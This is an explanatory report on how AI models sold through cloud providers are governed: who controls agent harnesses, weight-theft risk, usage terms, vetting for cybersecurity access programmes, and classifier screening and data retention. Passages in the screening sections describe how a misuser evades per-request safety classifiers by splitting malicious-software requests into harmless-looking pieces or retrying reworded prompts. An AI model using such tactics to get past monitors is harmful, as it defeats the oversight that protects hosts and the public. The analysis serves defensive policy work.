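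Three companies now affect what the agent does. OpenAI trained the model and wrote the harness, AWS runs both and enforces the permissions, and the bank decides what the permissions are. If the model tries to open another customer's file, its training might not stop it, but AWS will refuse the request unless the bank has granted access too broadly. An advantage of running agents inside a cloud is that the permission check works even when the model misbehaves.

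OpenAI depends on AWS to deploy any repair to its harness. If OpenAI discovers that the harness sometimes carries out an action after a user has cancelled the task, it can correct the code, but AWS still has to put the corrected version into service. AWS's public description of the product gives no deadline for doing so. Without access to the agent's logs, OpenAI may not notice the fault at all.

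Anthropic originally ran its equivalent product, Claude Managed Agents, on its own infrastructure. In November 2026 it began a private beta of a version that customers run themselves, in their own cloud or on their own premises (Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026)). In December AWS and Anthropic released a preview of a third version, which runs on a service that AWS operates. Anthropic, AWS or the customer may now control Anthropic's harness, so knowing that a company uses Claude Managed Agents no longer tells you who could stop one of its agents.

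Even when the developer hosts the model, it may know little about the harness. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on the user's computer. When it calls Claude through a cloud platform, it does not send error reports or usage data to Anthropic unless someone turns this on, according to Anthropic's *Feature availability*. This also applies to Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic runs the model and so receives the prompts, but may not learn what the agent did on the user's machine.

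### Keeping the weights from being stolen

Every additional host is another place from which someone could steal the weights. A thief would need only one complete copy to run the model without the classifiers, account checks or retention rules, and the developer could not stop this by suspending accounts.

There can be more copies of a model than companies running it. Customers can call the newer Bedrock version of Claude from 27 AWS regions. AWS passes many of those requests to other regions, but Anthropic's documentation lists seven where a customer can have a request served entirely within the region. Each of the seven must therefore hold a copy of at least one Claude model. AI Factories add locations in buildings that AWS doesn't own.

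The risk of theft grows with the number of sites that hold the weights. If each site had a 1% chance of theft in a given year, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one theft across n sites would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 3% for three sites and 8% for eight. The 1% is invented, and real sites are not independent. One flaw in AWS's software could expose all of its regions at once, in which case an eighth region would add little risk of a remote attack. It would still add some risk of theft by staff or visitors inside the building.

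Anthropic and OpenAI already rent computing from the companies that resell their models, so selling through those companies may not put the weights in new data centres. But a developer that rents machines can manage its own access controls and encryption keys, and it gives up that control when it delivers the model to Bedrock.

The companies disclose little about how they protect these copies. Amazon says that, for AI Factories, AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic", but it doesn't list those requirements or say who, if anyone, checked. Amazon also points to Nitro v7, the latest version of the hardware it uses to isolate customers' work. Nitro v7 is meant to provide "Zero Operator Access", so that AWS's own staff can't access the chips while the model is running. Сизов reports that Amazon gives this as one reason Anthropic allowed Claude into customers' data centres for the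 first time.

Amazon presents zero operator access mainly as a protection for customers' data. It probably helps protect Anthropic's weights too, because the chips hold the weights and the prompts in memory at the same time, and an AWS employee who cannot read the prompts should also have trouble reading the weights. In an AI Factory, physical access creates a separate risk, because the customer's guards and technicians work near the machines that hold the weights. To judge that risk, an outside observer would need to know whether the weights are encrypted on disk, who holds the keys and what happens if someone removes a server.

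Public information about the other clouds is no more detailed. Anthropic's guide to Foundry explains where prompts are stored under the Azure option but not how the weights there are protected. Anthropic keeps Fable and Mythos off Azure, which limits how many places hold its most capable models, whether or not that was the purpose. The Confidential Compute that Google planned to add to its OpenAI service could also make the weights harder to steal, depending on how Google sets it up.

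A safety team can improve on these announcements by keeping its own inventory. For each model, it should record every company and region that holds the weights, who controls the encryption keys, and when someone independent last tested the site. It should also record what the host must do with old copies, since someone could still use a retired model to do harm.

### A hospital that must keep its data in one cloud

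Suppose a US hospital keeps its patient records on AWS and has a rule that they must stay there. The hospital wants Claude Opus 4.8 to draft the summaries that patients receive when they go home. Claude Platform on AWS would break the rule, because Anthropic processes the data outside AWS's boundary. AI Factories would satisfy it, but the hospital would need a data centre with spare space and power. Since the rule doesn't require the data to stay on the hospital's own premises, the hospital chooses Bedrock.

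AWS offers Opus 4.8 to all Bedrock customers, so Anthropic does not have to approve the hospital. A few months later, someone steals a key that one of the hospital's programmers uses to call the model. Bedrock allows long-term keys, and those without an expiry date keep working until someone revokes them. The thief uses the key to get help with malicious software, splitting the work into small requests that each look harmless.

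If the hospital had bought Claude directly from Anthropic, Anthropic could have compared the requests, had staff read any it had kept, and blocked the account. It could then have changed its classifiers to catch the same method elsewhere. On Bedrock, Anthropic can do none of this itself. AWS's automated checks might catch one of the requests, but AWS does not store prompts or answers from Opus 4.8, so its staff could not read the earlier ones. The hospital's own logs, if it kept them, might be the only record of what the thief asked.

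The hospital can revoke the key and AWS can suspend the account, once either of them notices. Anthropic can train a later model to refuse such requests more reliably, but the only immediate step it could take on its own would be to withdraw Opus 4.8 from Bedrock, which would also remove it for every other customer there.

A hospital on Azure might not have to give up so much. If its rule is about where the machines are, it could use the Azure-hosted version of Claude in Foundry. Anthropic would still run the classifiers and review flagged prompts, and the retained content would stay on Azure, but classifier scores and billing data would go to Anthropic's systems. If the rule requires the cloud provider itself to process the data, the hospital couldn't use this version, because Microsoft names Anthropic as the data processor. The hospital's lawyers should settle which the rule means before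 anyone chooses a platform.

On Google Cloud, the hospital would probably choose the Google-managed version, which Google says complies with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. Anthropic would again depend on the host, here Google, to run the safeguards and suspend accounts.

A European hospital that needs its data processed within the EU has fewer options on Azure. An IT architect at a cancer care provider told Microsoft in mid-2026 that his organisation used OpenAI's models on Azure because it needed guaranteed EU processing, InfoQ reported. He asked whether Claude would offer the same and got no answer. Anthropic's guide to Microsoft Foundry still lists only global and US processing.

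## Setting usage rules and vetting customers on every platform

Anthropic cannot observe the hospital that buys Claude through Bedrock, but the hospital is still bound by Anthropic's usage policy, which customers accept by contract when they enable the model there. Such contracts mainly restrain customers who intend to keep them. For the models that could do the most damage, Anthropic and OpenAI also check who a customer is before granting access.

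### The rules a bank employee works under

When an employee of the bank sends Claude a question through Bedrock, four sets of rules apply. Anthropic's usage policy limits what anyone may do with Claude, whoever sells it. AWS's acceptable use policy covers everything customers do on its cloud. The bank also accepted a licence when it enabled the model, and it has its own rules for staff.

The licence connects the bank to Anthropic. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Bedrock, and anyone who uses it there agrees to Anthropic's commercial terms. Under the version dated August 2025, customers must answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and what they use Claude for. They may not resell Claude without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may suspend their access if it reasonably believes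 they or their users have broken its policy.

The bank's duty to police its staff comes from its contract with the cloud provider. AWS requires customers to immediately suspend any end user they know has broken the rules. OpenAI holds its direct customers responsible for their users, including people who reach its models through the customer's own application. A bank whose employees all share one login would have to suspend everyone to stop one person.

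Many end users are further away from the developer than this. Hyland, a software company, passes the rules down to its own customers in its *Additional AI Terms* (2026) by linking to AWS's service terms and AWS's page of model licences. If the bank bought a document system from such a company, and the system called Claude through Bedrock, a link in the supplier's contract would bind the bank to Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic might not know that the bank was using Claude.

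### Whose terms apply on each cloud

AWS, rather than the developer, sells some of the models on Bedrock. These include OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI has published and which AWS sells under OpenAI's licence and usage policy. OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models come with a contract called "OpenAI Services Agreement - Amazon Bedrock", according to OpenAI's application form. On Azure, by contrast, customers use OpenAI's models under Microsoft's product terms and AI code of conduct.

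| Service | Terms the customer accepts | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic's commercial terms and AWS's terms | AWS, through the account; Anthropic, by contract |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Anthropic's commercial terms and Google's terms, with an extra addendum for Fable and Mythos | Google, through the account; Anthropic, by contract |
| Claude in Foundry | Anthropic's commercial terms and Microsoft's terms for Azure | Anthropic and Microsoft |
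| OpenAI's cybersecurity models on Bedrock | OpenAI's agreement for Bedrock, its cybersecurity addendum and AWS's terms | AWS, through the account; OpenAI, by contract |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft's terms and code of conduct | Microsoft |
| OpenAI models on Google Cloud (private preview) | Not public | Not public |

"By contract" is a weaker power than it may look, because the developer needs the host to close the account.

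AWS can also enforce a developer's rules without being asked. According to ConductAtlas' *AWS Right to Suspend Access for Policy Violations*, an automated analysis of AWS's service terms, AWS may suspend a Bedrock customer for breaching a model developer's terms. AWS decides whether a customer has breached them, so its staff may have to interpret a policy that Anthropic wrote, and they could be stricter or more lenient than Anthropic's reviewers.

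### When two sets of rules conflict

Most differences between the rules are easy to resolve. The bank has separate contracts with Anthropic and AWS and must keep both, so it has to follow whichever rule is stricter. An older version of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock explicitly allowed customers to use Claude only in compliance with AWS's policies. The August 2025 version omits this condition and has a clause making the terms the whole agreement between Anthropic and the customer. That clause should not change the bank's duties to AWS, because AWS is not a party to the agreement.

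An exception from one company doesn't bind the other. If Anthropic allows a government agency to do something that Anthropic's usage policy normally forbids, the agency must still comply with AWS's policy, and a classifier that AWS runs might block the work because nobody told AWS about the exception. A customer with an exception should get the host's written agreement too.

A harder conflict arises when one contract requires what another prohibits. If the bank has promised its clients that no supplier will store their data, it can't also accept the 30-day retention that Anthropic requires for Fable. AWS then rejects the bank's request, so the bank goes without the model and no court has to decide which promise takes priority.

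Some contracts specify which terms prevail. For example, OpenAI's addendum for its cybersecurity models overrides its ordinary agreement on who pays when a third party sues over misuse, and removes the usual limit on what the customer might owe.

Anthropic can also change the rules after the bank has accepted them. It can update its commercial terms on Bedrock with 30 days' notice, which it may give simply by posting the new version. Since the terms refer to the usage policy instead of reproducing it, the bank's compliance staff have to watch Anthropic's website as well as notices from AWS.

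### Making rules follow the model

Anthropic's principle is that the same policies apply to a Covered Model wherever customers can buy it. Anthropic may designate a model as Covered when its abilities in areas such as software engineering, scientific reasoning or cybersecurity are "a substantial step up from prior generations" and make misuse more dangerous. It designated the first two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026.

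The definition contains no measurable threshold, such as a test score, and Anthropic alone decides which models meet it. This lets Anthropic act quickly when a new model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. It also means that cloud providers can't predict which models will need special treatment, and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic was wrong to leave a model off the list.

Designation formally applies the policies on every platform, but the cloud provider still has to implement them. It must identify the models concerned, get customers to agree to the extra terms and block those who don't. It must also change its systems to store what Anthropic requires and refuse accounts with incompatible settings.

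Google has built much of this. Its own label, "Advanced AI", covers all versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, so the stricter rules apply to new versions without anyone updating the list. Before a customer can enable one of these models, someone with authority to bind the organisation must accept Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum, once for each project. Acceptance requires a specific Google Cloud permission, which administrators can withhold from staff. The bank's legal department could use this to stop a programmer from agreeing to data sharing on the bank's behalf.

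In August 2026, Google's label also depended on how a customer used a model. Recent Opus and Sonnet models came under the addendum only when a customer turned on a setting meant for approved cybersecurity work. The bank's customer-service assistant and its security team could therefore use the same Opus model under different rules. This makes sense because Opus is more dangerous with some of its safeguards relaxed, but it means a list of models isn't enough to determine which rules apply. A safety team also needs to record which safeguards have been relaxed for each customer.

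AWS already enforces the storage rule, but its review process falls short of what Anthropic wants for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* states that Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. According to its documentation, AWS allows its staff to read retained Fable traffic, so Anthropic presumably means a more specific kind of review, though Anthropic doesn't explain what is missing.

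### How Anthropic vets security professionals

Usage rules for cybersecurity are hard to write because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A model that can show a bank how someone might break into its payment system can also show a thief. Anthropic's generally available models therefore block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The programme (CVP) relaxes those blocks for people whose identity and work Anthropic has checked. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded it to three tiers, covering Mythos models as well as recent Opus and Sonnet models.

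| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on power grids or flight systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

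All three tiers prohibit extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. CVP also leaves Anthropic's other safeguards in place, such as those for biology.

Anthropic itself checks applicants' identities, whichever cloud they use. The bank would apply through Anthropic's Verification Portal and link its cloud account to the application. It would have to give its legal name, address and registration number, and details of the person applying. Individuals need a physical passport, driving licence or similar document and may have to take a live selfie.

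Applicants for the middle tier must show that they do this kind of work. A bank with its own red team (staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses) needs proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate. It must name the team and its leader and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. It also needs evidence of skill, such as professional certifications or a redacted report from an earlier test. A small testing firm can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document recent client work.

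Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems, and they must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough on its own, and Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access.

These checks should stop someone who applies in the name of a newly invented company. They are less effective against a thief who takes over a real company's account, so Anthropic also sets security conditions. Applicants for Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, they can't use long-lived keys. The stolen key in the hospital example would have stopped working within a week under these rules, but they didn't apply to the hospital's ordinary Opus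 account on Bedrock.

Organisations attest to these controls themselves. On Anthropic's own service, software also keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements. Anthropic's guide describes no equivalent check for keys that a cloud provider issues. A safety team that relies on the seven-day rule should ask the cloud provider whether its systems enforce the rule.

Anthropic also limits what approved customers can do for others. A security firm needs separate permission to use its access for clients, and the clients can't prompt the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let an applicant's customers write their own prompts. Without this limit, one approved company could sell access to thousands of people whom Anthropic had never checked.

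### Where customers can use the programme

In July, Anthropic listed CVP as unavailable on both Bedrock and Google's platform, and Google's own documentation still described it as unsupported in August. Anthropic's December guide lists all three tiers as available on Google's Agent Platform. After approval, the customer links its Google project, turns on the tier and accepts Google's addendum. It must then enable data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location.

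Foundry and the Anthropic-managed services on AWS and Google Cloud also offer all three tiers. Access to Mythos through a cloud provider starts about five business days after approval. Customers who already have a spending commitment with Anthropic must also complete a form and accept a private offer in the cloud provider's marketplace.

Bedrock is the exception. Because it lacks the human review that CVP normally requires, Anthropic admits only organisations already exempt from data retention. Oddly, this means nobody keeps the prompts of the Bedrock customers who can use Claude with reduced cybersecurity safeguards.

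Anthropic has some grounds for treating these customers differently, because it knows who they are from granting the exemptions and restricts them to internal use. But an exemption from retention doesn't prove that a company's accounts are secure. If an attacker got into an account, investigators would have no stored prompts to examine unless the company had kept its own copies. Anthropic plans to address this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control. It was not yet generally available in early December.

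Anthropic now also sells its strongest cybersecurity model through Bedrock to parts of the US public sector. On November 30, it made Claude Mythos 5.2 available in AWS GovCloud (US), a separate part of Amazon's cloud for government work. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026), GovCloud is the first region where approved customers can use Mythos on work subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US export rules for military technology. An AWS director said in the announcement that US citizens operate the infrastructure.

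Agencies using GovCloud apply through CVP, so Anthropic decides who gets access and AWS runs the model. It is less clear how the review requirement works there, because Anthropic's general guide limits CVP on Bedrock to customers with a retention exemption and doesn't mention GovCloud. An agency's safety staff should find out whether the agency has such an exemption, because they may otherwise assume that AWS or Anthropic is watching for stolen credentials.

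### How OpenAI vets customers for GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general-purpose models with fewer safeguards, while Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for advanced security work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the newest of these security models on Bedrock, in November 2026, and it became available there on December 1. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set for a task.

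OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports, for an earlier model, how often it would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI therefore can't count on the model to refuse an attacker who gets into Daybreak Red, and most of the protection has to come from vetting customers and monitoring what they do.

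A company that wants GPT-6 Cyber starts by filling out OpenAI's application form. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona, an identity-verification firm, then contacts the company to check that it is a real business, and OpenAI does its own review afterward. On the form, OpenAI also tells applicants to expect a government ID check. Approval for Daybreak Red automatically covers GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate decision.

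A Bedrock customer then has to apply to AWS as well. AWS's *Daybreak Red* sets out this order for GPT-5.6 Cyber, and oaoage's *GPT-6 Cyber・Sol・Luna が Amazon Bedrock に* (2026) reports the same two steps for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI decides whether the customer is suitable, and AWS turns on access for the account, so either company can keep a customer out. But AWS's documentation does not indicate that AWS repeats the identity check. If OpenAI approves the wrong company, AWS may not catch the mistake.

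OpenAI's security conditions may not carry over to Bedrock either. On its own platform, OpenAI requires single sign-on for Daybreak Red and, by default, accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses the customer has registered. AWS instructs GPT-5.6 Cyber customers to generate a long-term API key. Careful customers could match OpenAI's conditions by adding network restrictions and using temporary credentials, but safety depends on whether AWS requires these measures, and it mentions no such requirement in its instructions.

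OpenAI's terms restrict Daybreak to a customer's own staff and approved purposes. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, ask for more documents or add conditions. Customers must report any significant change in what they wrote on the form, such as a change of owner at a security firm, and OpenAI relies on them to do so.

Developers also face commercial pressure to approve customers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) reports that OpenAI is offering companies in essential services up to $25 million in AWS credits, at $50,000 each, for use on Daybreak models by the end of March 2027. That would cover 500 companies if every one took the full amount. Hospitals and utilities need this help, and many could not otherwise afford it. But OpenAI would have to vet hundreds of organisations in four months while trying to increase sales.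 Figures on how many applicants it rejects would help outsiders judge how strict it is.

### Excluded countries and owners

Anthropic's list of supported countries applies to customers on Bedrock because the licence they accept includes it. The licence separately prohibits giving access to people or countries under US sanctions or export restrictions. A company in a country where AWS does business may therefore have no right to use Claude. If AWS has its own list, customers must satisfy both.

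The cloud region a customer selects determines where the model runs but doesn't show where the customer is. GPT-5.6 Cyber, for example, runs on Bedrock only in Ohio, but a company could send it requests from an office in another country. To apply a country rule, the host has to check the customer's registration and billing details and where its requests come from.

Ownership is harder to check than location. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported countries such as China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would fall under this rule even though Singapore is a supported country. Its address, bank card and the origin of its requests would all look normal, so someone would have to trace its ownership to detect the violation.

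The terms for Claude on Bedrock don't make AWS responsible for checking who owns a customer. Anthropic can ask a customer to verify its identity, but only if it knows the customer exists and has some reason for suspicion. For ordinary Claude models, the ownership rule therefore depends heavily on customers being honest and on whatever checks AWS does when it opens an account. A developer that wants a cloud provider to do more should specify in the distribution contract which company checks ownership, how often, and what happens when a customer is sold.

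Developers can vet customers more closely in the restricted programmes, because customers have to identify themselves to the developer. Under the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic can refuse an applicant because of the legal environment in which it operates. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the model's capabilities to another user and whether a government could compel the applicant to hand over access. This test can catch risks that a list of countries would miss, but its outcome is harder for applicants to predict. OpenAI's terms for cybersecurity models prohibit helping sanctioned entities or known malicious hackers.

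### The dispute with the US Defense Department

Government agencies often get AI models through a cloud provider or a contractor. Anthropic has offered Claude to federal and defence users through Bedrock and Google Cloud, and the defence software company Palantir began supplying it to US intelligence and defence agencies on AWS in 2024. In early 2026, a dispute over Anthropic's usage policy tested how far a developer's rules apply when others supply its models.

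The Defense Department wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

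The department argued that it was responsible for deciding how to use a lawful tool, and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. It said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. The company challenged the designation in court.

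The breadth of the ban mattered most for cloud providers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude and have military contracts. Under Hegseth's wording, they might have had to choose between selling Claude and keeping those contracts. Anthropic argued that the law allowed the department to restrict only the use of Claude in defence contracts, and the three providers said they would keep selling it for other work.

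Anthropic's policy still applied when the department used a cloud provider or contractor, so the department had to negotiate with Anthropic and could not get different terms from AWS or Palantir. But the dispute also exposed a risk for developers that sell through other companies. A government that objects to a developer's rules can pressure its distributors, which may have much more government business to lose than the developer does.

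Cloud platforms help address the department's concern about depending on one supplier, since an agency can switch to another developer's model without leaving its cloud. In June, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that new US national security orders told agencies to review their purchasing rules to allow "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". Access to several vendors makes agencies less vulnerable to one company's restrictions and makes it harder for developers to insist on them.

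Other developers do set limits for government customers, at least for specialised products. OpenAI's terms for government access to its cybersecurity models prohibit offensive operations and restrict use to approved defensive work. Contractors can use this access only for the government project OpenAI has approved. Anthropic is more cautious about admitting companies to CVP if they mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because such companies are more likely to pass the capabilities on.

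A contractor that uses Claude for both military and civilian clients has a reason to keep the work in separate cloud accounts. If a government restricts Claude on defence contracts, the contractor can close the military account and show that the civilian one was never used for that work. Separate accounts would also help it comply with Anthropic's rules, since an exception granted for one government client would not apply to the rest of its business.

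## Screening requests and keeping records

A developer cannot learn what customers do with a model by vetting them before they get access, and most customers of ordinary models are not vetted at all. Hosts therefore monitor the traffic itself. Classifiers score each prompt and answer as the service handles them, and the host can later analyse any records it has kept for patterns that no single request would reveal.

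### Scoring each request as it arrives

Microsoft publishes the fullest account of the first layer. If the bank used an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft's classifiers would assess the employee's prompt and the model's answer during the request. They give each text a harm category and a severity level, and the service filters out anything above the threshold for the bank's deployment. The main filter covers four categories, including hate, sexual content and violence, and Microsoft stores nothing for this screening. Every customer can adjust the thresholds but needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off.

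This layer works best on plainly harmful requests, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. It is also the only layer that can stop an answer before the user sees it. But a classifier's only input is the text of one request. The bank's security team and someone attacking the bank could ask the same question, word for word, about extracting passwords from a computer's memory. The thief in the hospital example exploited this limit by splitting the work into small pieces. Starting a new conversation for each piece makes the misuse even harder to detect, because then no request contains any of the earlier ones.

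An attacker can also keep trying. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful prompts, and each new wording has an independent 5% chance of getting past it. The attacker then has roughly even odds of getting at least one prompt through in 14 attempts, and a better than 99% chance in 100. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that recognises one wording will often recognise similar ones, and the model may still refuse a prompt that gets through. Even so, a classifier that catches most harmful prompts can be weak against an attacker who keeps trying. But 100 attempts from one account would leave about 95 flags, which anyone counting flags by account would easily notice.

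### Looking for patterns afterwards

Microsoft's second layer does this counting. According to Microsoft, it scores customers on how often their traffic contains harmful content, how severe that content is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated attempts to get around a model's safeguards raise the score. The system may then select a sample of the suspicious prompts and answers for review. Another AI model reviews them first, and Microsoft employees step in when its result is too uncertain or the automated system is unavailable. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, which usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

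A host can do some of this without keeping any text. In April 2026, AWS described using classifier results to find recurring behaviour on Bedrock without storing prompts or answers. Anthropic also keeps the results from its safety classifiers for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) on its own service, to enforce its usage policy.

Suppose the thief using the hospital's account sends 40 requests, and a classifier for malicious software scores each one 0.3, below the 0.8 that would trigger a block. A host that keeps only the scores could notice 40 mildly suspicious requests from an account that normally writes discharge summaries, but nobody could read the requests to find out what they were for. If the host also keeps the text, a reviewer could read the requests together and work out their purpose. The host could also run a better classifier over last month's traffic after learning of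 a new method of attack.

Keeping only flagged traffic falls between these two approaches. It works well against the attacker who sends 100 versions of one prompt, because most of them get flagged and stored, but it keeps no text from the thief, whose requests never reach the flagging threshold.

Even when records are complete, analysing them reveals misuse only after the model has answered, so it mainly helps stop later requests. If a campaign lasts longer than the retention period, the records of its start are lost. Patterns are also hard to recognise without knowing which requests came from the same person. According to Microsoft, abuse monitoring on Azure covers the customer's whole resource, meaning its deployment of the service. If 5,000 bank employees share one resource, a single employee's misuse is mixed in with everyone else's work.

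Microsoft offers customers a separate tool that ranks their users by signs of abuse, but it works only if the bank sends an identifier for each user along with the prompts. The identifier can be a random code that only the bank can connect to a name. Sending one takes little effort, and it means the bank doesn't have to search its own logs for the user responsible when Microsoft's email arrives.

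### What each host keeps by default

The table gives the rules for ordinary models. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have stricter ones.

| Service | What the host stores | How long | Who may read it | Who can opt out | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | Traffic that a classifier flags | Up to 30 days | Software only | Eligible customers, on request | No content; statistics not public |
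| Claude on Bedrock | Nothing | Not applicable | Nobody | Not applicable | No content; statistics not public |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Suspicious prompts | Up to 90 days | Authorised Google staff | Master-agreement customers automatically; others on request | No sharing of content described |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Prompts and answers for possible human review | Not public | Authorised Microsoft staff | Customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, on request | No content; statistics not public |
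| Claude in Foundry and other services Anthropic runs | Flagged prompts and answers, and possibly others | Up to 2 years if flagged | Anthropic, if flagged | Customers Anthropic approves | Whatever its own systems record |
| OpenAI models on Google Cloud (private preview) | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Under AWS's rules in April 2026, monitoring was fully automated and stored no content from any model. OpenAI's proprietary models, whose weights it doesn't publish, then arrived on Bedrock. By November, AWS was keeping flagged traffic from all OpenAI models except four open-weight ones, for what it calls "automated offline abuse detection".

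AWS staff normally read this traffic only for models whose developer requires human review, and AWS lists only the Fable models as having that requirement. So apparently only software checks how approved customers use GPT-5.6 Cyber on Bedrock, although OpenAI trained that model to carry out requests its other models refuse. OpenAI's separate agreement with those customers may provide for further checks. For every model, AWS may also store and review suspected child sexual abuse material and report it to the authorities.

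If the bank lets AWS pass its Bedrock requests to other regions, AWS stores any flagged traffic in the region that processed it, which may be outside the country the bank chose. Turning off the "store" setting in one of Bedrock's interfaces means the customer can't retrieve the exchange, but AWS may still keep it for safety purposes. Only setting the retention mode to "none" guarantees that AWS stores nothing.

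OpenAI and Anthropic may learn a little about misuse of their models on Bedrock. In April, AWS stated that it might share anonymised classifier results with developers. OpenAI could use these results to see, for example, that flags for cyberattacks had doubled since a new model came out, but not who was responsible or how the attacks worked. The November version omits this statement. It rules out sharing retained prompts and answers but doesn't mention statistics, so it is unclear whether developers still receive them.

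If classifiers on Google's platform detect suspicious activity, Google Cloud may log the customer's prompts to check whether the customer broke its rules. Google keeps these logs in the region the customer chose but doesn't encrypt them with the customer's keys. It describes logging only prompts for ordinary models, but it logs answers too for Fable and Mythos. A reviewer with only the prompt can see that someone asked for malicious software but not whether Claude supplied it.

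These rules date from August 2026, two months before Google announced its preview of OpenAI's models, so they don't show how Google will treat those models. They describe sharing with Anthropic only for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For an ordinary model such as Opus 4.8, Anthropic has no stated way to learn what Google's reviewers find.

Microsoft no longer publishes how long it keeps prompts from OpenAI's models on Azure. Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, quoted an archived page from September 2024 that set a 30-day limit on keeping all prompts and answers. Simon could no longer find that limit in the documentation. Microsoft says its reviewers can open only content that the monitoring system has flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern, and only with a manager's approval. It also says that reviewers for deployments in the European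 Economic Area work there.

None of that content goes to OpenAI, and the models on Azure have no connection to OpenAI's own services. Microsoft may give some other developers a customer's contact details and volume of use if it hosts their models in its catalogue and sells them by the token, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*. It does this so that developers can contact customers about their models. A sudden jump in one customer's volume might be a sign of stolen credentials, but a developer couldn't distinguish the theft from a successful product launch.

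Anthropic learns far more on the services it runs itself, because its own systems flag content and its staff can review the results. What it keeps when nothing is flagged is less clear. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company will delete prompts and answers within 30 days. The November version of *API and data retention* says ordinary prompts and answers are not retained by default. Both allow flagged content to be kept for two years, and the June version also allows the classifier scores to be kept for seven. A customer that has to tell its regulator what a supplier stores should ask Anthropic to confirm the current rule in writing.

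Because these defaults differ so much, the customer's own logs can matter more than the host's. Anthropic recommends that Foundry customers log their activity for at least 30 days. This advice matters even more for ordinary Claude models on Bedrock, because AWS keeps nothing from them.

### Customers who opt out

Large customers get exemptions most easily. Google automatically exempts any customer with a master agreement, a contract that replaces its standard terms of service. It calls this an exemption from logging and doesn't specify whether the classifiers still run on those customers' traffic. Its other customers can apply using a form. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers that have one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme, and it may set stricter conditions for some advanced models. AWS considers each account and model separately, in coordination with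 the developer. OpenAI also requires prior approval on its own service.

Sellers have good reasons to favour these customers. A hospital or bank may have a legal duty to keep its records confidential, and the seller usually knows who the customer is. Large companies can also afford to monitor their own staff, and OpenAI makes exempt customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

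But an exemption also makes a stolen account more useful to the thief. Microsoft acknowledges that its detection may be less accurate without human review. Google's automatic exemption is the hardest to defend because it depends on which contract a customer signed, so a company could qualify without anyone checking whether it handles confidential data or keeps its own adequate logs.

"Zero data retention" also means different things to different sellers. AWS defines it as writing no request or response to durable storage. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years even when a customer has zero data retention, and the arrangement doesn't cover some features. For example, batch requests are stored for 29 days, and Anthropic's system won't block them to warn the customer. Microsoft's software may still check the traffic of a customer exempt from human review. If it finds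 severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to agree to human review again to reduce the customer's risk of losing access.

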